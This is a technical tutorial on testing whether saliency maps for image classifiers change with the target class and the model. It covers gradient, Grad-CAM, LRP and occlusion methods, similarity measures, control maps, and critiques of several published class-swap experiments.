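# How to test whether saliency maps are class-discriminative and semantically meaningful

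## What a saliency map claims, and how two maps are compared

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns one number for each class it has learned, such as "tiger cat", "boxer" or "tennis ball". A saliency map is meant to show which parts of the picture influenced one of those numbers. It is an array with one importance value per pixel or small region, usually displayed as a heatmap over the picture. Each map applies to one picture, one trained model and one class. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, describe such maps as answers to the question "Where does the model look?" and list medical uses, including chest X-rays and the diagnosis of glaucoma from photographs of the retina.

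*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) opens with a photograph of a cat and a dog, and compares saliency maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer", the dog's breed. An older method, guided backpropagation, produced nearly identical maps for the two classes. With the paper's own method, also called Grad-CAM, each map covered the animal of its class and left out the other.

A saliency map for "cat" that covers the cat is only weak evidence that the cat raised the model's "cat" score. A program that outlines every animal would also cover the cat, as would one that always colours the middle of the frame, if the cat happened to be there. To test whether the map depends on the class, one can request a map for the dog in the same image and see whether the coloured region moves. To test whether it depends on the model, one can change the model and see whether the map changes. Even if the map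 passes both tests, the network may have relied on the cushion under the cat instead of the cat itself.

### Scores and target classes

For a picture $x$, the last layer of the network produces a raw score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. This raw score is the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The target class is the class whose score the map should explain. The user chooses it, and it can differ from the class the network predicts. For example, a user can request a map for "boxer" when the network predicts "tiger cat".

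The choice between logit and probability matters more than it looks. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ran into it when they generated artificial pictures to represent a class. An optimiser can raise the probability of a class by pushing down the scores of the others, so they maximised the raw score instead. Maps have the same problem. Differentiating the softmax gives

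$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

so a "cat" map made from the probability contains the "dog" gradient with a minus sign. With only two classes the effect is total. The two probabilities add up to one, their gradients are exact negatives of each other, and once someone drops the signs the "cat" map and the "dog" map are the same map, whatever the network has learned. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, allow either score in their definition of a map, so it is worth checking which one an experiment used. The formulas below use the logit.

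### The methods

The simplest method uses the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. If the score were a linear function of the pixels, $S_c(x) = w_c^T x + b_c$, the size of each weight would measure how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function with weights $w = \partial S_c/\partial x$ approximates it near a given image. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of this derivative at each pixel and kept the largest value across the three colour channels. A large value means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. Gradient times input multiplies the signed derivative by the pixel's value, giving $x \odot \partial S_c/\partial x$, where $\odot$ is multiplication pixel by pixel.

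Gradients fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the function rises from 0 to 1, yet it is flat at $x=2$, so the gradient there gives $x$ no credit at all. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline picture $x'$, usually all black, and adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real picture:

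$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example this gives $x$ a credit of 1, the full rise. In general the values sum to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$. Computing them takes 20 to 300 passes through the network. The formula gives exactly zero to any pixel with the same value as the baseline, so a black patch of fur can never count as important against a black baseline.

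Guided backpropagation changes the rules for computing the gradient. Most of these networks consist of units that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, an operation known as ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation sends the signal back through such a unit only if its input was positive on the way forward. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a second condition, that the returning signal itself be positive. With $f^l$ for the activations of layer $l$ and $R^l$ for the returning signal:

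$$R^l = \mathbf{1}[f^l > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

The pictures are much sharper. Springenberg and colleagues themselves point out that the result is no longer a true gradient.

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, where the network still keeps track of position but has left single pixels behind. That layer holds a stack of feature maps $A^k$, each a coarse grid that records where some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju and colleagues average the gradient of the class score over each grid of $Z$ cells to get a weight, then add up the grids with those weights and drop the negative values:

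$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM drops the negative values because those regions probably belong to other classes in the picture, and the paper reports that without this step the maps sometimes highlight more than the desired class. For the VGG network in the paper's experiments, the map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which is then stretched to the size of the picture. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the stretched map by the guided backpropagation map to restore fine detail.

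Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the class score as a quantity to share out. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the score at the output and pass it backwards so that the total stays the same at every layer. In their basic rule a unit $k$ with relevance $R_k$ hands each unit $i$ below it a share in proportion to what $i$ had contributed on the way forward:

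$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of the connection. Positive relevance at a pixel is evidence for the class, and negative relevance is evidence against it. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, so two LRP maps of the same prediction can differ. One common variant adds a small number $\varepsilon$ to the denominator to keep it away from zero. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, uses this variant in the last layer and a different rule in the convolutional layers. On ReLU networks without bias terms, the $\varepsilon$ variant reduces to gradient times input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) collect this and other such equivalences in *Local Additive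 Feature Attribution*.

The remaining methods need no gradient. They hide part of the picture and record how the score changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across the picture and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network answered "tennis ball". Later methods hide many regions at once. RISE averages random masks, weighting each by the score of the masked picture, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the scores of partly hidden pictures. All these methods are slow because each partly hidden picture requires another pass through the network. Because Zeiler and Fergus recorded the probability, their method also has the softmax problem. In the cat-and-dog photograph, covering the dog would raise the probability of "cat" even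 if the "cat" logit did not change.

### Sensitivity, relevance and faithfulness

A method is class-sensitive if its map changes when the target class changes. It is class-discriminative if the map for each target class marks the evidence for that class and leaves out the evidence for other classes. Selvaraju and colleagues use "class-discriminative" to mean that the map localises the target category in the image. This definition is easier to check, but it assumes that the evidence for a cat lies on the cat.

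A method is model-sensitive if its map changes when the model's learned weights change in a way that alters what the network computes. Two networks can have different weights and still return the same output for every possible picture, and Sundararajan and colleagues require that a method give both the same map.

Semantic relevance is the degree to which the map falls on an object or part that people have named and outlined in the picture, so it depends only on the map and the annotated picture. The pixels inside the outline are called the mask.

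Faithfulness is a separate property from these. It is the agreement between the map and what the model used to reach its score. Users usually want faithfulness, but nobody can measure it directly, because there is no true map to compare with. The common substitute is to remove the features a method ranked highest and see how the network responds. Nielsen and colleagues count a method as having high fidelity if the network's performance then drops sharply. Sundararajan and colleagues object that a picture with features removed may look like nothing the network met in training, and the score may drop for that reason alone. They report that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the effects of the damaged picture, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving method. This is much of the reason researchers test the narrower properties, which they can do by switching the target class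 or overwriting the model's weights.

A saliency map can easily have some of these properties without the others. Summing the absolute activations of a network's last convolutional layer at each position gives a heatmap that depends heavily on the learned weights but is the same for every class, so it is model-sensitive without being class-sensitive. A program that colours the left half of the frame for "cat" and the right half for "dog" produces a class-sensitive map, but the map is class-discriminative only in pictures where the cat is on the left and the dog is on the right.

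Faithfulness and semantic relevance can conflict. Sundararajan and colleagues show a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients marked pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. A test that measures the share of importance inside a box around the butterfly lowers the method's score for marking the leaf. The score drops by the same amount whether the leaf helped the network reach its answer, and so belongs on the map, or played no part and was marked by mistake.

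A faithful map can also highlight the same region when the target class changes. A network may well use much the same patch of striped fur as evidence for both "tiger cat" and "tabby", in which case the two maps should be similar. An image with a cat and a dog makes a better test because the animals occupy different parts of the frame, so evidence on their bodies cannot overlap.

### Measuring how alike two maps are

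In most of the experiments, the experimenter computes a map, changes the target class or the weights, computes a second map and measures how similar the two are. Several similarity measures are in use, and they can give very different results for the same pair.

Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by importance and correlates the ranks. It runs from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order), and it does not depend on how a method scales its values. For methods with signed values, it can be computed on either the signed values or their absolute values, and the results can differ greatly. For example, a method might give four patches (the cat's ear, the cat's flank, the dog's muzzle and the dog's flank) the values 4, 2, −3 and −1 for "cat" and −4, −2, 3 and 1 for "dog". These maps separate the classes cleanly, and their signed correlation is −1. But the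 correlation of their absolute values is +1, which on its own would suggest that the method's maps do not depend on the class.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, comes from the study of image quality, where it serves to compare a compressed picture with its original. It slides a small window over both maps and compares brightness, contrast and pattern inside it:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

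The $\mu$ are the means of the two windows, the $\sigma^2$ their variances, $\sigma_{ab}$ their covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows. SSIM is higher when the maps share local texture, which a rank correlation over the whole map can miss. Two empty windows also get the maximum score of 1, so two maps with a few marked spots on a blank background can score high even if the spots are in different places.

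Cosine similarity treats each map as a list of numbers and computes $a \cdot b / (\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert)$. Two independent maps of Gaussian noise have a cosine near 0, but taking their absolute values raises it to about 0.64 ($2/\pi$), even though the maps are still unrelated. A cosine of 0.7 between two unsigned maps therefore indicates much less similarity than the same value between signed maps.

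Top-k overlap is the share of the most important k per cent of pixels that two maps have in common. It suits the way people read heatmaps, since the eye goes to the brightest spots. Two unrelated maps share k per cent of their top pixels on average. At k = 5 in a 224 by 224 picture, that means about 125 of each map's 2,509 top pixels coincide by chance. Dividing by the union of the two sets instead, as some papers do, lowers this chance level from 5% to about 2.6%. A Grad-CAM map from a 14 by 14 grid has only 196 independent values, so its top 5% is about ten cells, and a shift of one or two cells changes the overlap considerably.

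To find the low end of some of these scales, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared gradient maps for 50 photographs with maps of Gaussian noise. Spearman with signs, Spearman without signs and SSIM all averaged within 0.001 of zero. This is a lenient baseline because real saliency maps don't resemble white noise. Maps of the same photograph tend to share its outlines and busy regions, which alone can raise their scores above zero. For a higher reference point, Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which explanations of the same prediction had a median Spearman correlation below 0.5. Two maps can thus be expected to have about a moderate correlation when only the method differs and the class and model stay the same.

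### Four control maps

A control map is made without explaining the model, so testing one shows the score a map can get with no explanation. The four control maps below fail in different ways.

| Control map | Changes with the target class? | Changes with the classifier's weights? | Falls on the named object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge map | No | No | On its borders, and on every other border in the picture |
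| Fixed blob in the centre | No | No | Whenever the object is in the middle |
| Noise redrawn at every call | Yes, at random | Yes, at random | At chance level |
| Outline from a separate segmentation model | Yes | No | Yes, if the segmentation is good |

An edge map marks where brightness changes sharply. It depends only on the picture, and Adebayo and colleagues chose it as a comparison because it closely resembles the output of some saliency methods. The centre blob is cruder, a soft disc that doesn't depend on the picture at all. It does well on overlap tests because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle.

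Random noise, redrawn for every map, exposes a different mistake. The noise maps for "cat" and "dog" have nothing in common, so a test that only measures change between classes would rate the noise as highly class-sensitive. The test can avoid this mistake by also computing the "cat" map twice. Two noise maps for "cat" differ as much as the maps for "cat" and "dog" do, while a method that responds to the class should give nearly the same "cat" map both times.

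The hardest control to beat is the outline drawn by a segmentation model, a separate network that traces the borders of objects. A segmentation model that accepts class names will trace the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog" without using the classifier. Its outlines would pass the class test in the cat-and-dog photograph and score near the top on overlap with human masks. Only a change to the classifier shows that the outline doesn't depend on it, because the outline stays the same. Some published methods depend partly on the classifier. For a localisation contest, Simonyan and colleagues used the brightest 5% of pixels in their gradient maps to learn the colours of the object and the dimmest 30% to learn those of the background, then let a colour segmentation program draw the border. The classifier supplied the starting points, but the shape of the final outline came largely from the colours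 of the photograph.

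## Does the map change when the target class changes?

The class-swap test answers this question with two maps of the same picture, made for two target classes on the same network. In full, the test runs as follows:

1. Pick a picture and compute the network's logits.
2. Compute a saliency map for one target class, usually the class the network predicts.
3. Compute a second map for another target class and change nothing else.
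4. Put the two maps on a common scale and measure their similarity.
5. Repeat for several hundred pictures and compare the typical similarity with two reference values, the similarity of unrelated maps and the similarity of two maps for the same class.

The difficulty of the test depends largely on the choice of the second class. The class with the second-highest logit often looks like the predicted class, and the network may use much the same evidence for both. The lowest-scoring class is usually unrelated to the image. A randomly drawn class, which Sixt and colleagues used in their random-logit test, is also nearly always absent from the image if the network has 1,000 classes. It is unclear what a good map for an absent class should look like. It might be blank because nothing supports the class, or strongly negative over the main object because that object counts against the class.

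The way the maps are scaled in step 4 can also change the result. Suppose the "cat" map has the values 4 and 6 on two patches and the "dog" map has 0.4 and 0.6. Dividing each map by its maximum, as most display software does, makes them identical. Without this division, they differ by a factor of ten, even though they mark the same patches in the same proportions.

### Swapping to an unlikely class

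In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) compared the saliency maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes in each picture. They used 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, with one from each of its 1,000 classes. For each picture, they computed both maps at several layers of a VGG16 network and measured the Spearman correlation between them. In one picture, the highest-scoring class was "Cardigan Welsh corgi" and the lowest was "black widow spider". They reasoned that because the picture contains no spider, the spider map should be uninformative and its correlation with the corgi map should be close to zero.

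Guided backpropagation and excitation backprop, which passes only positive contributions back through the network, had correlations close to 1 at every layer. Contrastive excitation backprop, which subtracts the signal against the class from the signal for it, had the correlations closest to zero. Grad-CAM had negative correlations, as did two methods that sum gradients, or gradients times activations, over a layer's channels. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to the network having learned opposite relationships for the two classes.

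That explanation is a good reason not to treat zero as the ideal score. If fluffy fur raises the "corgi" logit and lowers the "spider" logit, an accurate signed map is positive on the fur for "corgi" and negative for "spider", so the two maps have a strongly negative correlation. Random noise, redrawn for each map, would have an average correlation of almost exactly zero, so it would score better than the accurate method if zero were the ideal. Only correlations near 1 are clearly a bad result.

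In the same experiments, linear classifiers trained on the network's intermediate layers separated the classes better the deeper the layer. Grad-CAM gives every position the same channel weights, so it cannot separate a cat from a dog at an early layer, where the same feature maps respond to both. It can therefore fail a class-swap test at one layer of a network and pass it at another.

Rebuffi and colleagues proposed a remedy that works with any saliency method. Before computing the map, they take one small training step that makes the network favour the target class. This weakened the correlation between the two maps for nearly all methods. But the step depends on the target class, so the "corgi" and "spider" maps come from slightly different networks. Some of the difference between the maps may therefore come from the training step.

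In *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) compared maps by L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences between two maps) rather than correlation. They used the same two randomly chosen ImageNet classes, numbers 981 and 589, for 1,000 pictures on a VGG19 network, so nearly all of the pictures must have contained neither class. The distances between the two classes' maps were much larger for gradient maps, SmoothGrad (an average of gradient maps over noisy copies of the picture), LRP and the paper's own method than for guided backpropagation and the related deconvnet.

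Deep Taylor decomposition, which also propagates relevance backwards layer by layer, fell in between, and Deng and colleagues examined individual images to find out why. If both logits had the same sign, the two maps were almost identical and their distance was zero. If one logit was negative, the map for that class was zero everywhere and far from the other map. Because the method only switched a single map on or off according to the sign of the logit, they classed it as insensitive despite its higher average distance.

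L2 distance also grows with the size of the values, so multiplying all of a method's maps by ten would raise its average distance tenfold. Scaling each map to length 1 first removes this effect, but the squared distance then equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\cos\theta$ is the cosine similarity, so it gives the same information as the cosine.

### The two leading classes

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compared the maps for a harder pair of classes, the network's first choice and its runner-up. They tested four convolutional networks of different designs (ResNet-50, VGG-19, DenseNet-201 and ConvNeXt-Large) on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a dataset of 32-pixel-wide images in 100 classes. For each combination of network and dataset, they drew 1,000 validation images and kept those the network classified correctly. For each image, they recorded what share of the top 5% of pixels the two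 maps had in common.

They tested five existing methods and their own, also called CASE. The existing methods all combine the feature maps of one layer, as Grad-CAM does, but obtain the weights differently. Score-CAM, for example, masks the picture with each feature map and measures the effect on the class score.

For every combination they ran a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the pictures by how far their overlap is from 50% and checks whether the ranks of those below 50% add up to more than the ranks of those above. The null hypothesis was a median overlap of at least 50%. They counted a p-value below 0.05 as evidence that a method separates the classes. The table gives their p-values for networks trained on ImageNet. The last column repeats the DenseNet test at a different layer.

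| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet, last convolution | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet, final normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.8734 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0179 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

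Four of the five existing methods failed on ResNet-50, and four failed on VGG-19. Williamson and colleagues conclude that many widely used methods produce nearly identical maps whatever the class, but the table supports a weaker claim.

Two unrelated maps share about 5% of their top pixels, so the 50% threshold is ten times the chance level. With enough pictures, a method with a median overlap of 45% would pass. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the data did not show a median below 50%. The p-value of 0.87 for Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt is little evidence either way. A p-value of 1 is more informative, because it means that overlaps above 50% clearly outweighed those below. But a typical overlap of 65% would produce the same p-value as one of 100%, and only the second would mean that the method ignores the class. The table lists no overlaps, so a reader cannot tell these cases apart.

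The coarse grid adds to the uncertainty. On ResNet-50 it has only 7 by 7 cells, so the top 5% covers two or three of them, and a change in one cell can move a picture across the 50% mark.

DenseNet looked like an exception because every method passed on it. The result held when Williamson and colleagues retrained the network on CIFAR-100 from five different random starts, but not when they kept the same network and computed its ImageNet maps at the final normalisation layer, just before the classifier. At that layer, four of the five existing methods had a p-value of 1.

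Williamson and colleagues attribute the reversal to sparse activity. At the last convolution, fewer than 20 channels were active for the average class, compared with about 1,050 at the normalisation layer, and they infer that the few active channels are highly specific to each class. But a map from the last convolution also covers less of the network than one from the normalisation layer. Each layer in the last block of DenseNet-201 adds 32 channels to the ones it receives, and the classifier uses all 1,920 that have accumulated, so the map covers only 32 of the channels behind the prediction. Those 32 may well separate the classes, but the evidence in the other 1,888 could still be largely the same for both classes.

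CASE is a version of Grad-CAM with an extra step. From the network's errors on held-out pictures, it finds the classes that the network most often confuses with the target class $u$. Williamson and colleagues report that three such classes are enough. The method averages their gradients into $\bar\gamma$ and removes from the target's gradient $\gamma_u$ the part that lies along this average:

$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2 + \epsilon}\,\bar\gamma$$

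Here $\langle \cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the dot product, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. This step is a projection that leaves only the part of the gradient at right angles to the average of the confused classes. CASE then combines this part with the layer's activations and, like Grad-CAM, drops negative values.

The runner-up will often be one of those confused classes. The projection pushes the two maps apart by design, so CASE's passing everywhere is not very surprising. As a separate check, Williamson and colleagues removed the most salient pixels and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On ResNet-50, the average fall was 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, not a significant difference. On VGG-19, LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147) did significantly better than CASE (0.132). The maps were more distinct but didn't mark pixels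 that mattered more to the prediction. However, this check doesn't measure whether the pixels separate the two classes, and separating them was the purpose of the projection.

### An exact explanation that fails

Some classes share most of their evidence. If a network computes each logit as the sum of contributions from four image patches, the list of those contributions explains the logit exactly.

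| | Ears | Fur | Grass | Collar | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Dog | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Cat minus dog | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The cosine similarity of the first two rows is

$$\frac{4\cdot 1 + 6\cdot 6 + 0\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 1}{\sqrt{52}\,\sqrt{38}} = \frac{40}{44.5} \approx 0.90$$

and the fur is the top patch in both. By either measure the method looks insensitive to the class, yet both maps are correct. The fur is the strongest evidence for a cat and also the strongest evidence for a dog.

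The third row shows what separates the classes. The ears favour "cat" by 3, the collar favours "dog" by 1, and the fur favours neither. The row sums to 2, which is the gap between the logits. With only two classes, this gap gives "cat" a probability of 0.88. Users often want to know why the "cat" score is higher than the "dog" score, which the third row explains. The first row explains why the "cat" score is high, and a method that produces this map instead is not wrong.

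CASE uses a projection instead of a subtraction, which can give different results. It works on gradients within a layer, but applying the same formula to the four contributions illustrates the difference. Removing the "dog" direction from the "cat" row leaves about (2.95, −0.32, 0, −1.05), and only the ears remain after the negative values are dropped. Removing the "cat" direction from the "dog" row leaves about (−2.08, 1.38, 0, 1), so the "dog" map marks the fur and, less strongly, the collar. The two maps have no patch in common and would pass any class-swap test, even though the strongest patch in the "dog" map is the fur, which favours neither class.

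Two classes can also depend on different features in the same place. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) studied a network that rates photographs of faces on 40 attributes, including "big nose" and "pointy nose". They made maps for both attributes with input gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Every map highlighted the nose, and a viewer could not have told which attribute it was for.

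To find out whether the two outputs used the same features, Cohen and colleagues altered the faces. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it, and changed the code step by step until the "pointy nose" output had fallen, typically by 0.6. They then measured how much each of the other outputs had changed on the new face and divided that by the change in "pointy nose". A ratio of 1 means that both outputs changed by the same amount in the same direction, and a negative ratio means that they moved in opposite directions. The average ratio for "big nose" was −0.86. When they lowered "big nose" instead, the ratio for "pointy nose" was −0.42.

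The outputs respond to the shape of the nose in largely opposite ways. An importance heatmap can show that the nose matters, but not which shape raises the score. A class-swap test on these maps would find almost no difference between two classes that the network clearly separates. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the altered faces can also miss features, because the autoencoder can only change those it can represent.

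### A term shared by every logit

How similar the maps for two classes are can also depend on something that has no effect on the network's predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret, in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), start from a basic property of softmax. If someone adds the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, the probabilities stay exactly as they were, because the new factor cancels:

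$$\frac{\exp(S_c + g)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k + g)} = \frac{\exp(g)\exp(S_c)}{\exp(g)\sum_k \exp(S_k)} = P_c$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit doesn't change the classifier's predictions, but it changes the gradient of each logit from $\partial S_c/\partial x$ to $\partial S_c/\partial x + \partial g/\partial x$. Since $g$ can be any function of the image, this can change the gradient maps in almost any way.

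In the four-patch example, suppose $g$ adds 20 to both logits whenever the grass is present. The "cat" row becomes (4, 6, 20, 0) and the "dog" row becomes (1, 6, 20, 1). Their cosine similarity rises from 0.90 to 0.99, and grass is now the top patch for both classes. If $g$ instead subtracts the average of the two original rows, the rows become (1.5, 0, 0, −0.5) and (−1.5, 0, 0, 0.5), and their cosine similarity is −1. In all three versions, the probability of "cat" is 0.88 and the difference between the rows is (3, 0, 0, −1), because a term shared by both classes cancels in both calculations.

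*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet so that its logits changed but its probabilities did not, and then used Grad-CAM to locate a soccer ball. Maps computed from the altered logits were badly distorted and kept highlighting the upper left corner of the picture, while maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same.

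A trained network's logits can share a large term even when nobody has added one. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, which a shared term leaves unchanged, so the loss doesn't penalize it. The logit maps for two classes may therefore look alike because of a component that doesn't affect the network's choice between them.

Using probabilities removes the shared term, but if two classes have almost all the probability, their maps will be nearly negatives of each other, whatever evidence the network used. For a network with many classes, a simple alternative is to subtract the mean logit from each logit before computing the map. This also removes the shared term, but it doesn't force the maps for the two leading classes to be near negatives.

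### Deleting what the wrong map marks

The tests so far compare maps with each other, but we can also check whether each map predicts the behaviour of its own class. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, did this for a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into small patches and combines information across them. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures with two or more labelled objects, and first discarded pairs of labels that described the same object, such as "notebook" and "laptop".

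For each picture, they chose one class and tracked its logit as they blurred more and more pixels, from most to least important in one run and in the reverse order in another. With an accurate map, the logit falls quickly in the first run and slowly in the second, so the area between the two curves is large. They then repeated both runs for the same logit, using the pixel order from the other class's map. If a method ignores the target class, both maps give the same order and the same area.

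The first and last columns of numbers below are the areas that Brocki and colleagues published. The middle one follows by subtraction.

| Method | Area, map for the right class | Area, map for the other class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth CDAM | 827 | 4 | 823 |
| CDAM | 632 | −107 | 739 |
| Integrated CDAM | 669 | −39 | 708 |
| Grad-CAM | 643 | −38 | 681 |
| Integrated gradients | 574 | 34 | 540 |
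| Gradient times input | 439 | 6 | 433 |
| Relevance propagation | 643 | 350 | 293 |
| Partial LRP | 348 | 345 | 3 |
| Attention map | 393 | 393 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | −4 | 7 | −11 |

CDAM is the paper's own method, which multiplies the activation of each patch in the last block by its gradient. The other two CDAM rows are averaged variants. The attention map is computed without the target class, so its difference of 0 is expected. Partial LRP gives nearly the same result. Relevance propagation has the same area as Grad-CAM for the right class, but its map for the other class has more than half of that area, so much of what it marks is common to both classes. For CDAM and Grad-CAM, the other class's map has a negative area, so the pixels it ranks highest tend to be evidence against the class under study.

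Redrawn noise scores poorly on this test, unlike in a plain comparison of maps. It ranks the pixels at random for both classes, so both areas and their difference are near zero. The difference can also be near zero when a map marks pixels that matter regardless of the class, as Partial LRP does. The first column is needed to tell these two cases apart. SmoothGrad's map failed even for the right class, so its low difference is weak evidence about whether the map changes with the class.

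*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reviews three scores built around the choice between two classes. The Class Deviation Score deletes pixels and measures the effect on the target class but not on the alternative. Contrastive AUC tracks both classes but multiplies their probabilities, which can give misleading values when the second class starts with a very low probability. It also relies on a threshold that works poorly on maps with few zeros. Contrastive Drop adds a correction for sparse maps but has the same two problems.

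Elisha and colleagues propose a score based on subtraction. Let $A$ be the predicted class and $B$ the highest-scoring other class from the same family, such as "convertible" for a sports car. The saliency method first makes a map of the evidence for $B$ over $A$. They black out the top 10% of that map, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and compute the area under the gap between the two probabilities:

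$$\mathrm{CCS} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\alpha}\big[P_A(x_\alpha) - P_B(x_\alpha)\big]$$

Here $x_\alpha$ is the image with the pixels in the top fraction $\alpha$ of the map removed. If the map highlights the evidence for the convertible, removing those pixels should leave the sports car with a much higher score than the convertible. Three further scores apply the same idea to groups of classes, for example with a map of what distinguishes cars from trucks.

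For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a method called IIA scored 25.1, ahead of Grad-CAM at 22.6 and integrated gradients at 13.5. These scores have no clear zero point, because the gap between the two classes can be large before any deletion. If the intact picture gives the sports car a probability of 0.90 and the convertible 0.05, the gap is already 0.85. That would raise even a random map's score, and the published comparison has no control map to measure by how much.

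IIA ranked only third on the older Contrastive Drop, and Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that Contrastive Drop is flawed. Their argument assumes that IIA should rank first, and three of them also helped develop IIA. Their objections to the multiplication and the threshold are stronger because those objections do not depend on which method ranks first.

### Reading a pass or a failure

Passing this test shows only that the two maps differ. Random noise redrawn for each class would also pass, as would outlines from a separate segmentation model. Computing each map twice exposes the noise. This check also matters for real methods such as RISE and LIME, which hide random parts of the picture and so give a slightly different map on every run. If two "cat" maps correlate at 0.70 and a "cat" map and a "dog" map correlate at 0.68, the target class has had almost no effect, even though 0.68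 alone might look like a reasonable pass.

A map that stays the same when the target class changes has several possible causes. The method may ignore the target class, or the network may use the same evidence for both classes. The logits may also share a large term, or the classes may depend on different features in the same location. Testing many classes helps separate these causes, since a network is unlikely to use the same evidence for a corgi, a teapot and a fire engine. A method that returns almost the same map for all of them probably ignores the class, unless the logits share a large term.

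The experimenter can also look for two classes that the network demonstrably treats differently. In the four-patch example, hiding the ears lowers the "cat" logit by 4 out of 10 and the "dog" logit by 1 out of 8. A method that gives the ears the same share of importance in both maps must be wrong about at least one class. Such pairs are easiest to find in pictures with several objects, where hiding one animal can lower its logit while barely changing the other's.

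## Why some methods give nearly the same map for every class

Excitation backprop, deep Taylor decomposition and guided backpropagation all start from the score of the target class, but they lose most of the information about which class it was as they pass relevance down through the network to the pixels. This is why they did badly in the class-swap tests.

### Rules that pass back only positive relevance

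The basic LRP rule counts negative contributions as well as positive ones. A popular variant, the $z^+$-rule, counts only the positive ones:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}^+}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}^+}$$

Here $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Excitation backprop and deep Taylor decomposition use the same rule, which is also called LRP-α1β0 in the LRP literature.

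For each layer, these shares form a matrix $Z$ with one column per upper unit and one row per lower unit. No entry is negative, and each column adds up to 1 because the rule hands on all the relevance it receives. The map for class $c$ is the product of all the layers' matrices, applied to the logit:

$$R^{(0)} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, S_c\, e_c$$

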